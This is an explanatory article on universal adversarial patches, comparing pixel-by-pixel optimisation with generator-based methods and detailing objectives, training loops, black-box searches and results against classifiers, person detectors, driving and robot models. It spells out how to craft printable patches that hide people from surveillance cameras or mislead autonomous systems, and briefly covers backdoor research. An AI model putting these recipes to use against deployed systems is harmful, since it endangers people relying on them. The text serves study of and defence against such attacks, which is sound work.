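# Universal adversarial patches: pixel-space optimisation and generator-based attacks compared

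## What a universal adversarial patch is

A universal adversarial patch is a small image that makes a computer vision model err on almost any picture containing it. An attacker computes the patch once, without needing to know the scene where it will be placed, and can print it as a sticker. In the best-known demonstration, from *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a widely used image-recognition network, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, the network labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

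Researchers find such patches mainly by adjusting the patch's pixels directly or by steering an image generator, a network that produces pictures, until its output has the same effect. The two methods tend to produce patches that look different.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

An image classifier takes in an array of numbers and returns one probability for each class on a fixed list. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels amounts to 150,528 numbers, since every pixel holds a red, a green and a blue value. Much of the work on patches uses classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose competition version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The network first computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

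$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

With scores of 3 for "bee", 1 for "fly" and 0 for "toaster", the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a bee and 2.17 if it shows a fly. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

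The same calculation, backpropagation, can run one step further and give the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows how much raising each colour value in the picture would raise or lower the loss. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used pixel gradients to find out what a classifier had learned about a class. They held the weights fixed, started from a blank image and changed its pixels step by step to raise the score of that class. Gradient-based attacks also change the picture while holding the weights fixed, which is the reverse of training.

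### Faint perturbations and patches

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they showed that a change too faint for a person to see could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method. It takes the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the picture $x$, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds a small multiple of the result to the picture:

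$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

A perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to make the network GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph of a panda.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes suffice because their effects add up over many input values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$. Moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. For 150,528 values and an average weight of 0.01 (a made-up figure), a step of 0.007 raises the score by about 10.5, which multiplies the odds of that class by more than 30,000, although no single pixel changes visibly. Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing because its contributions cancel on average. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the group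 argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

Attacks of this kind limit the norm of the change, which measures its size. The max norm, $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any one value. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 2 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture gives a max norm of 2 and an $L_2$ norm of about 776. An attacker who keeps the norm small may change every pixel, but only slightly.

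A patch works under the opposite restriction. It replaces a small area of the picture completely and leaves the rest alone. Inside that area the pixels may take any value that an image can hold, so the attacker's budget is one of area and not of faintness. A square of 56 × 56 pixels, for instance, fills one sixteenth of a 224 × 224 picture. People can see a patch perfectly well. Brown and colleagues replied that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that a person who does notice the sticker may take it for a piece of art. (An attacker can still add a norm limit if the patch has to stay close to some innocent starting image, and they tried this too.)

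Denoising or rescaling an image can weaken a faint perturbation, but *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) notes that these methods do less against patches because a patch's pixel values are unrestricted. That freedom also lets a patch depict a whole picture, which a faint perturbation cannot.

### Universal, targeted and black-box attacks

The early adversarial examples were image-specific: each picture needed its own perturbation, and a new picture meant a new computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one fixed perturbation could serve for most pictures. They looked for a vector $v$ with a small norm such that the predicted label $\hat{k}$ changes with high probability over natural images $x$:

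$$\Pr\left[\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

"Universal adversarial perturbations" (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) describes a single perturbation that changed the label a network called VGG-F gave to 93.7% of images not used to compute it. The perturbation altered no colour value by more than 10, while the largest value in an average image is about 250. A universal patch applies the same idea to a small area of the image. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch for its average effect over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that it could not depend on any one background.

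An attack is harder when the same patches must work on every image. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about pictures, first with separate patches for each image and then with the same patches for all. The universal version needed more queries to the model and more patches, because the regions to which the model is most sensitive vary from image to image.

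An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker picked in advance, such as "toaster". The untargeted attacker increases the loss for the true label, and the targeted attacker reduces the loss for the chosen one. Targeted patches also exist for other kinds of model. *Dynamic Deception*, a 2026 paper on pedestrians and autonomous cars, trains one that makes an object detector report a stop sign where the patch lies.

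Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. With this knowledge, an attacker can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only final labels. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

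An attacker without access to the gradients can search for a patch by trial and error. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) does this against vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The attack uses only model outputs to find a universal pattern for the surface of a ball in the robot's workspace. The attacker can also optimise the patch on an available model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works against a model it was not optimised on.

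How well a universal attack transfers between models varies considerably. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on the network VGG-19, where it changed 77.8% of labels. It changed 73.5% on the closely related VGG-16 and 53.6% on GoogLeNet. A perturbation computed on GoogLeNet changed only 39.8% of labels on VGG-19. These figures are for faint perturbations, not patches. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that most existing patches against robot models overfit to a single model and fail on others, and they designed a method to improve transfer.

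### Scoring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attack achieves its goal. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether that goal is a chosen label (targeted) or any wrong label (untargeted). Brown and colleagues pasted each patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen images. If a patch designed to produce the label "toaster" did so on 300 of 400 images, its targeted success rate would be 75%. If another 60 images got some other wrong label, its untargeted success rate would be 90%.

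Two other measures are easy to confuse with this score. The fooling ratio of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counts every change of label, including the occasional change from a wrong label to the right one. Other studies report the average confidence in the target class. If a patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.4 on every image and no other class scores higher, its success rate is 100% and its average confidence is 40%. A control is useful with any of these measures, because an ordinary picture of a toaster might also make a classifier output "toaster". Brown and colleagues tested such a picture, and it did far worse than their optimised patches.

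Attacks on object detectors need a different score from attacks on classifiers. A classifier gives the whole picture one label, so a patch only has to outweigh everything else in view. A detector labels each object separately and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Brown and colleagues therefore expected a detector to report a toaster patch as one more toaster and to label the objects around it as before. Attacks on detectors often aim instead to make the detector miss an object, such as a person carrying the patch.

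The usual measure is average precision (AP), which Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, define step by step. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object's box well enough. The measure of overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, and the usual threshold is 0.5. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67 and a match. Precision is then the fraction of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector has found. Both depend on how much confidence one demands before accepting a box. AP sums up the whole range of thresholds. In the version that Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, give, with $P_n$ and $R_n$ for precision and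 recall at the $n$th threshold, it is

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1}) P_n$$

Take a set of photographs with four people in it, for which a detector returns four boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Recall rises at the first, second and fourth box, so AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. When all four people in this example carry a patch, the detector misses three of them, and its confidence in the fourth drops to 0.50, below the false box's 0.70. Recall reaches 0.25 at a precision of 0.5, so AP falls to 0.125. A lower AP under attack means a stronger attack. AP figures from different papers are only comparable if they use the same overlap threshold, and some benchmarks average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to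 0.95.

### Generators and latent spaces

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent, into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Training adjusts $D$ to tell real images $x$ from generated ones, and adjusts $G$ so that $D$ fails:

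$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, in the ideal case, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach this state. After training, only the generator is needed to make images.

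A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly applying a network trained to remove random noise from images. This takes a lot of computation on full-size images, so the latent diffusion model, from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), works on a compressed version instead. A separate network, the autoencoder, learns beforehand to compress images into smaller arrays of numbers and to expand those arrays back into images. The diffusion model denoises one of these smaller arrays, and the second half of the autoencoder turns the result into pixels. An added mechanism lets a text prompt guide the denoising.

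In both cases a fairly short list of numbers determines the picture, and each list can be treated as a point in latent space. Moving through that space means changing the numbers. A small step typically alters the picture slightly, perhaps changing the angle of a head or the colour of a background, and a straight line from one latent to another passes through a series of intermediate pictures. In pixel space, nearly every possible array of values looks like static, so nothing in particular leads a search that follows the gradient to an object. A search through latents mostly produces images that resemble the generator's training photographs, at least while it stays near the latents that training covered.

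### Two patches for one task

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) present two patches designed to make the ImageNet classifier ResNet50 label pictures of bees as flies. They made one by optimising pixels with the method of Brown and colleagues, and it shows fine, high-frequency texture without any coherent object. They made the other by changing the activations inside a GAN, and it shows coloured circles that are easy to describe. One pair is not enough to establish what caused the difference. The generator is the obvious candidate, but penalties on rough texture can also make a patch smoother, with or without a generator, and the classifier under attack also affects what the search finds.

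## How a patch is optimised pixel by pixel

Casper and colleagues made their textured fly patch with a method that Brown and colleagues published in 2017. Later attacks changed the loss, the kind of model or how gradients are obtained, but most still repeat the same cycle of pasting the patch into a picture, computing the loss and changing the patch's pixels to lower it.

### The objective

For a target class $\hat{y}$, Brown and colleagues look for the patch $p$ that makes the following average as large as possible:

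$$F(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P_{\hat{y}}\big(A(p, x, l, t)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $l$ is a location in it, and $t$ is a transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of all three. The patch application operator $A$ applies $t$ to the patch, places it at $l$ in $x$, and returns the altered image. $P_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the target class for that image.

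Maximising this logarithm is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss with the target class in place of the correct one. The logarithm heavily penalises failures. A patch that gives "toaster" a probability of 0.5 on each of two pictures has an average log-probability of −0.69. A patch that reaches 0.99 on one picture and 0.01 on the other averages −2.31, so the objective favours the patch that works moderately well on both.

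Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the pasting step with a mask $\mu$, an array of the picture's size that holds 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else:

$$x \oplus \delta = (1-\mu) \odot x + \mu \odot \delta$$

The sign $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\delta$ is the transformed patch. The result shows the patch inside the mask and the picture everywhere else. Gradients pass through the formula because it uses only multiplication and addition. They also pass through rotation and rescaling, because each pixel of the transformed patch is a weighted sum of pixels of the original.

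*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the average over transformations and named it expectation over transformation. Adversarial examples computed for a single view often stopped working after a small change of angle or lighting, so Athalye and colleagues optimised the average over a range of views. For flat pictures they used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, shifts, noise and changes of brightness. They altered 1,000 pictures, each with a randomly chosen target class, and on average the classifier reported the target in 96.4% of the transformed views. They then 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball, which it labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100.

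Each of those results concerns one picture or one object. Brown and colleagues also averaged over background pictures, which makes the patch universal. However, Athalye and colleagues found that averaging over a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the picture, and their method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range.

### One training step

Nobody can compute the average over all pictures and placements exactly, so the attacker estimates it from a few random draws at a time. A single step runs as follows:

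1. Sample one or more training pictures and, for each, a location, an angle and a size.
2. Rotate and rescale the current patch to match.
3. Paste the result into the pictures.
4. Run the pictures through the attacked model, whose weights stay fixed, and compute the loss.
5. Backpropagate the loss to the patch's pixels and average the gradients over the draws.
6. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
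7. Clip the values, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

A patch can be optimised on few photographs. Pintor and colleagues used 20, each from a different class and none from the target class, and went through them 5,000 times to optimise patches of 50 × 50 pixels. They rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis, but kept its size fixed. They tested the patches on 5,000 other photographs.

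Other attacks vary the details. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, sample one picture and one location per step. Their loss raises the target class's score and lowers the score of the class that currently leads. They stop when the target's probability has stayed at 0.9 or above for 30 steps in a row. Two other attacks target robot models. *DRIFT* (2026) starts from a plain grey patch and takes 500 steps. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, make 14,000 updates with Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel value, and average each update over eight random transformations.

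Pixel values must be clipped to the normal range for the patch to be a real image, but clipping weakens the attack. Karmon and colleagues made universal patches that filled 2% of the picture. Inception v3 classified 89% of unseen pictures as the target class when the patch was unclipped, and 74.1% when it was clipped.

### What universality costs

A picture of four pixels is enough to show why a universal patch is weaker than one made for a single place. Let the pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the score of the target class be

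$$S = 3x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4$$

The patch is a single pixel with value $p$. If it always covers the first pixel, the score is $3p - x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, and the gradient with respect to $p$ is 3. If it can land on any of the four pixels with equal probability, the gradient is the average of the four weights, (3 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.

Both gradients are positive, so both attackers end up with a white patch, but they gain different amounts from it. The table gives the change in score compared with a mid-grey patch of value 0.5, for a white patch at every position and for a patch whose colour the attacker can choose separately at each position.

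| Pixel covered | Weight | Gain with white everywhere | Gain with the best colour for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 (black) |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

An attacker who controls the location gains 1.5 every time. Without that control, the average gain halves to 0.75, even if the attacker can choose a new colour for each position. If the attacker must use one colour everywhere, the average falls to 0.5 and the gain at the second pixel becomes negative.

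The example omits the difficulty of making one patch work on many pictures. In a linear score the gradient does not depend on the rest of the picture, but in a deep network it does, and gradients from different pictures partly cancel. The example also exaggerates the effect of moving the patch. A patch of many pixels can contain a pattern, and convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so moving a pattern usually weakens the attack less than moving a single pixel.

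Experiments by Karmon and colleagues give an idea of how much effectiveness a patch loses in a real network by being universal. They first made patches for one picture and one location. Shifting such a patch by a single pixel was enough to bring back the original label with high confidence. They then made universal patches of the same size and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 unseen pictures. Without clipping, Inception v3 classified the picture as the target class in 91% of cases with the tailored patches and 89% with the universal ones. Confidence differed more, with the target's probability reaching 0.9 in 75% or 79% of the tailored cases (the paper gives both figures) but only 43% of the universal ones.

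Universal patches may also need to be larger than patches tailored to one picture. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, attacked a VGG network without using its gradients. Patches of 40 × 40 pixels, with content and location tailored to each picture, produced a chosen label on 72.7% of pictures. Universal patches at random locations needed 50 × 50 pixels, 56% more area, to reach 70.8%. However, the tailored attack needed more computation. It used about 23,000 queries to the model per picture, or more than 11 million for the 500 test pictures, while each universal patch took at most 100,000 queries and could then be applied to new pictures without any more.

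Some target classes are much harder to produce than others. When Karmon and colleagues put their clipped universal patches on pictures of bees, the average probability of the target class was 0.99 for "baseball" but only 0.12 for "volcano". They suspect that a small patch can imitate a class with a characteristic local texture more easily than one with a characteristic overall shape.

### The 2017 experiments

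Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the single-model attack, they optimised and tested a patch on the same classifier. In the ensemble attack, they optimised one patch on all five classifiers and averaged its success over them. In the held-out-model attack, they optimised a patch on four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. They tested a range of patch sizes, each on 400 pictures, and used an ordinary picture of a toaster as the control.

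"Adversarial Patch" reports its results as curves of success rate against patch size. Karmon and colleagues estimate that the patch must cover roughly 10% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time when the attacker has access to the attacked model. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, that is a square with sides of about 71 pixels. The control, an ordinary picture of a toaster, did much worse, so the attack must do more than show the network a toaster.

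Later results on held-out models are less favourable to the attacker, at least for smaller patches. Pintor and colleagues optimised ten patches, each covering 5% of the picture, jointly on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. These networks classified 26%, 43% and 61% of test pictures, respectively, as the target class. The rate was only 9% for GoogLeNet, 11% for Inception v3 and 2% for MobileNet, which were not used in the optimisation. The patches still caused many other errors, lowering GoogLeNet's accuracy from 70% to 47%.

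Some of that fall may occur because any patch hides part of the picture, whatever its pattern. Pang and colleagues tested this with a plain grey patch covering 5% of the camera image of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. The model's average task success rate fell from 69% to 48%, almost exactly as much as with a patch of random noise. An untargeted attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a blank patch for comparison. Targeted attacks have less of this problem, because a grey patch will rarely make a classifier output the attacker's chosen class, such as "toaster".

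For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed the patch on a standard colour printer. They presented photographs and a video as evidence, but no success rate over many scenes. They advised readers who print the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. They also tried it on a commercial image-recognition app that they had not used in the optimisation, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the photograph. They thought this weaker result might be because they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce.

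### Holding a patch close to a chosen picture

Brown and colleagues describe two ways to make the patch less conspicuous. The first limits every pixel value to a distance of at most $\epsilon$ from a starting picture:

$$\|p - p_{orig}\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

The second adds the $L_2$ distance between the patch and a chosen picture to the loss. This penalty allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay close to the picture. The experiment used a tie-dye pattern as the chosen picture and a mask to shape the patch like a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness but had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues put the area needed for about 90% success at 35% of the attacked image, compared with 10% for the plain patch.

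*Dynamic Deception* uses the same kind of penalty on a patch that makes a detector report a stop sign:

$$L_{total} = L + k \, \|p - d\|_2$$

$L$ is the attack loss, $d$ the disguise and $k$ a weight. The gradient of the distance always has length 1, so the penalty pulls the patch towards the disguise with constant strength $k$. The optimisation settles where the attack loss pushes the other way with equal strength. A mountain scene gave poor results as a disguise, so the group switched to a red camellia, which was easier to combine with the attack because its colour and shape are closer to those of the target class, a stop sign.

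### Attacks on object detectors

A detector returns a list of boxes instead of one label, so the attacker needs another loss. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set out to hide people from the detector YOLOv2 with a printed square of about 40 × 40 cm. YOLOv2 divides the picture into a grid and proposes five boxes per cell. Each box comes with an objectness score, the estimated probability that it contains any object at all, and a score for each class. The group minimised

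$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

In the main version of the attack, $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the picture. If even the highest score is low, the detector reports nothing. $L_{tv}$ is the total variation of the patch, a penalty on rough textures. $L_{nps}$ is the non-printability score, which adds up how far each pixel's colour lies from the nearest colour in a set $C$ that a printer can produce:

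$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

The training loop differs from the one for classifiers mainly in where the patch goes. Thys and colleagues ran the detector on pedestrian photographs to find the people, so they didn't need hand-labelled pictures. They then pasted the patch onto the centre of each person's box. They rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, randomly varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise.

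The table compares three choices for the detector term: the objectness score, the score for the class "person", and the product of the two. It shows the share of people that the detector still found at a fixed confidence threshold. The first figure is necessarily 100%, because the same detector supplied the reference boxes.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
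| Minimising the "person" score | 78% |
| Minimising the product | 39% |
| Minimising objectness | 26% |

Lowering only the "person" score tends to make the detector predict another class. One patch from the product version grew to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. This is an early example of pixel-space optimisation producing a recognisable object without a generator. The resemblance also made the patch transfer less well, since a detector trained on a dataset without teddy bears cannot predict that class. Even the objectness patch failed to transfer well to detectors with a completely different architecture, such as Faster R-CNN.

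A patch can also disturb a detector without covering any object. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can lie anywhere in the picture and makes the detector miss the objects around it. It lowered the mean average precision of a YOLO detector from 65.7% to 0.02%. This contradicts what Brown and colleagues had expected, which was that a patch would not affect the detection of other objects. However, they were considering a toaster patch, while Liu and colleagues optimised theirs for the detector.

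An attacker can make a detector report an object that is not there by optimising the patch to produce a false box. *Dynamic Deception* uses a loss that combines errors in the box's class, confidence and position, measured against a confident stop-sign detection at the patch's location. Attacks that hide objects have changed less since 2019. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) still adds terms for printability (weight 0.01) and total variation (weight 2.5) to the detector loss and averages over random transformations.

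### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only query the model has to replace step 5 of the loop. One option is to estimate the gradient from changes in the output. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* uses a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which needs only two evaluations of the loss per step:

$$\nabla_P L \approx \frac{L(P + c\Delta) - L(P - c\Delta)}{2c} \cdot \Delta^{-1}$$

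Here $\Delta$ contains a random +1 or −1 for every pixel value of the patch $P$, $\Delta^{-1}$ is its entry-by-entry inverse, and $c$ is a small number. The attacker shifts all pixel values at once, first in the directions given by $\Delta$ and then in the opposite directions, and compares the two losses.

The four-pixel picture shows how rough such an estimate is. Suppose the patch now covers all four pixels, so that the true gradient of the score is (3, −1, 1, 1). For $\Delta$ = (1, 1, −1, 1), the fraction in the formula equals 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the estimate is (2, 2, −2, 2). Two of its four signs are wrong. Each entry is the correct value plus the other pixels' gradient values with random signs, and these extra terms cancel only when many estimates are averaged. A colour patch of 50 × 50 pixels has 7,500 values, which makes the noise far worse.

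Natural evolution strategies reduce the noise by averaging over several random directions per step. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses 20 directions per step, two evaluations per direction and 150 steps, or about 6,000 queries per patch. *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) combines estimated gradients with expectation over transformation and roughly halves the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell from 68% to 34%.

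Random search does without gradients altogether. Croce and colleagues start from a patch of randomly placed squares in saturated colours. At each step they repaint a random square within the patch and keep the change only if the loss falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on, and near the end the changes affect single colour channels. The program computes the loss on 30 training pictures and draws new pictures and locations every 10,000 queries, so that the patch does not become specialised to one set. With universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels on a VGG network, ten target classes and 100,000 queries per patch, they compared several methods:

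| Method | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Optimising on a ResNet and transferring the patch | 1–3% |
| Estimating gradients from queries | 35–46% |
| Random search | 64–73% |

The last row gives figures for three ways of proposing changes. Random search did considerably better than imitating gradient descent with noisy gradients, and transfer from a single other network hardly worked. Real gradients still help. For patches of 40 × 40 pixels tailored to single pictures, an attack with full access to the VGG network succeeded on 99.4% of pictures, compared with 72.7% for random search.

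Gradients may also be unavailable because part of the attacker's own simulation is not differentiable. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) seeks one patch for infrared vision-language models, and renders, warps and pastes each candidate before testing it. It uses an evolutionary search, which compares whole patches by their average loss under random transformations and builds new candidates from the better ones.

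### Where the patch lies

Expectation over transformation usually treats all locations as equally likely, although patches work better in some places than in others. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured these differences using the patches of Pintor and colleagues. They moved the patches across ImageNet pictures on a two-pixel grid and recorded more than 100 million predictions by a ResNet50. They counted an attack as successful if the network gave any wrong label to a picture it had classified correctly without the patch.

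Kimhi and colleagues tested a 50 × 50 pixel patch with the target class "plate". It succeeded on 39% of pictures when placed at random positions. When they counted a picture as fooled if any position produced an error, the figure was 84%. For the "electric guitar" patch, the figures were 32% and 94%. The patch's position therefore mattered more than which of the two patches was used.

They also tested a placement rule that doesn't require querying the attacked model. A separate segmentation network marks the pixels that probably belong to an object, and the patch goes where it covers the most of them. For the "plate" patch, this raised success on the ResNet50 from 39% to 46%, and on three other ordinarily trained classifiers by six or seven percentage points. On a ResNet50 trained with adversarial examples, the gain was three points.

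The best-position figures are high even for small patches. Shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the picture, the "plate" patch still caused an error at one or more positions in 69% of pictures. But the grid has thousands of positions, and a picture near the border between two classes counts as an error if the patch changes its class at just one of them. Kimhi and colleagues did not test a blank patch for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these errors come from the pattern and how many from hiding an important detail. The same is true of the segmentation rule, which is designed to hide as much of the object as possible.

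Attackers who tailor a patch to one picture can optimise its location as well as its content. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) also try shifting the patch a fixed number of pixels up, down, left and right at every step of the loop. They keep the shift that increases the loss for the true label the most, if any shift increases it. *InfraQR* (2026) fixes the location first, by sliding a plain grey square along the edges of the picture and choosing the place where it does the most harm. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) learn promising locations from earlier queries and enlarge the patch only when progress stalls. Their attack suppressed the YOLOv5 detector's most confident class on 77.5% of pictures. A version without the learned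 placement did slightly better, at 78.9%, so a more elaborate search for the location does not always help.

A universal patch cannot adapt its location to each picture, but its maker can narrow the range of locations in advance. Thys and colleagues always put theirs at the centre of a person, and most of their failures occurred where the patch was off-centre. *DRIFT* goes further and fixes the patch at the bottom centre of the view from a robot's wrist in all 696 camera frames used for optimisation. In the four-pixel example, this corresponds to covering the first pixel every time, which gives a gradient of 3 instead of 1 as long as the patch stays there.

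## Why one patch works on many images, and how the attacked model shapes its look

Pintor and colleagues needed only 20 photographs to optimise patches that caused errors on many others, even though a deep network's response to a patch depends on the rest of the image. Researchers have looked for the reason in the task classifiers learn, the geometry of their decisions, their internal activations and the training data.

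### Salience

Brown and colleagues think the attack exploits the classification task. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn which item is the most prominent, or salient. In their view, the patch determines the predicted label because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. That would also explain why an ordinary picture of a toaster was so much less effective than the optimised patch.

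Their prediction that a patch would not disturb a detector's other detections rests on the same reasoning. The patch by Liu and colleagues is one counterexample, and Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) provide another in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*. They attacked a traffic-light detector with patches that covered 0.45% of a street scene and did not overlap the lights. The detector missed more lights, with recall falling from 0.47 to 0.37. Mean average precision fell much further, from 0.41 to 0.09, partly because the detector also reported lights that did not exist. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) describes patches designed for this kind of remote effect, which sit in a corner and are optimised to disturb the network's features across the whole picture.

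Salience is also more a description than a mechanism. It leaves open which property of the pattern makes the network treat it as prominent.

### Pattern or obstruction

An experiment from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, helps to separate the effect of a patch's pattern from that of its presence. TrojAI dealt with backdoors, flaws that an attacker plants during training and that stay dormant until a trigger appears in the input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes patch attacks on classifiers that name the traffic sign in a 256 × 256 pixel picture. The testers optimised patches against each model and compared them with plain black patches, patches of random noise and pictures of a traffic sign outside the model's classes.

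Each patch was either in the top right corner of the background or on the sign itself. The background patches were 16, 32 or 48 pixels wide and covered 0.4% to 3.5% of the picture. Those on the sign covered 5% to 75% of its area.

| Content | In the background | On the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No effect at any size | The most effective of the three controls; small patches still worked in some cases |
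| Random noise | No effect at any size | Some effect when large, success almost always below 10% when small |
| Unrelated sign | Variable, far below the optimised patch | Some effect when large, success almost always below 10% when small |
| Optimised | Consistently strong when large, usually below 20% when smallest | The most effective at every size |

A patch in the corner covers nothing important, so its pattern causes almost all of the effect. A patch on the sign works partly by covering it, as the results for black patches show. Grey patches tested on robot models likewise did considerable harm by hiding part of the view.

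The unrelated sign is the most interesting control for the salience account. It is a real, well-formed object of the general type the model is meant to recognise, yet it did far worse than the optimised pattern. Reese and colleagues suggest that the largest background patch works by becoming the main sign in the picture for the model. If so, the patch's success depends on its salience to the network, which differs from what a person would notice. Their patches were less universal than those of Brown and colleagues, however, because each attack used pictures of only one class of sign and the background patches always stayed in the same corner.

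### Correlated decision boundaries

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where the predicted label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain universal perturbations by the geometry of this surface around different images.

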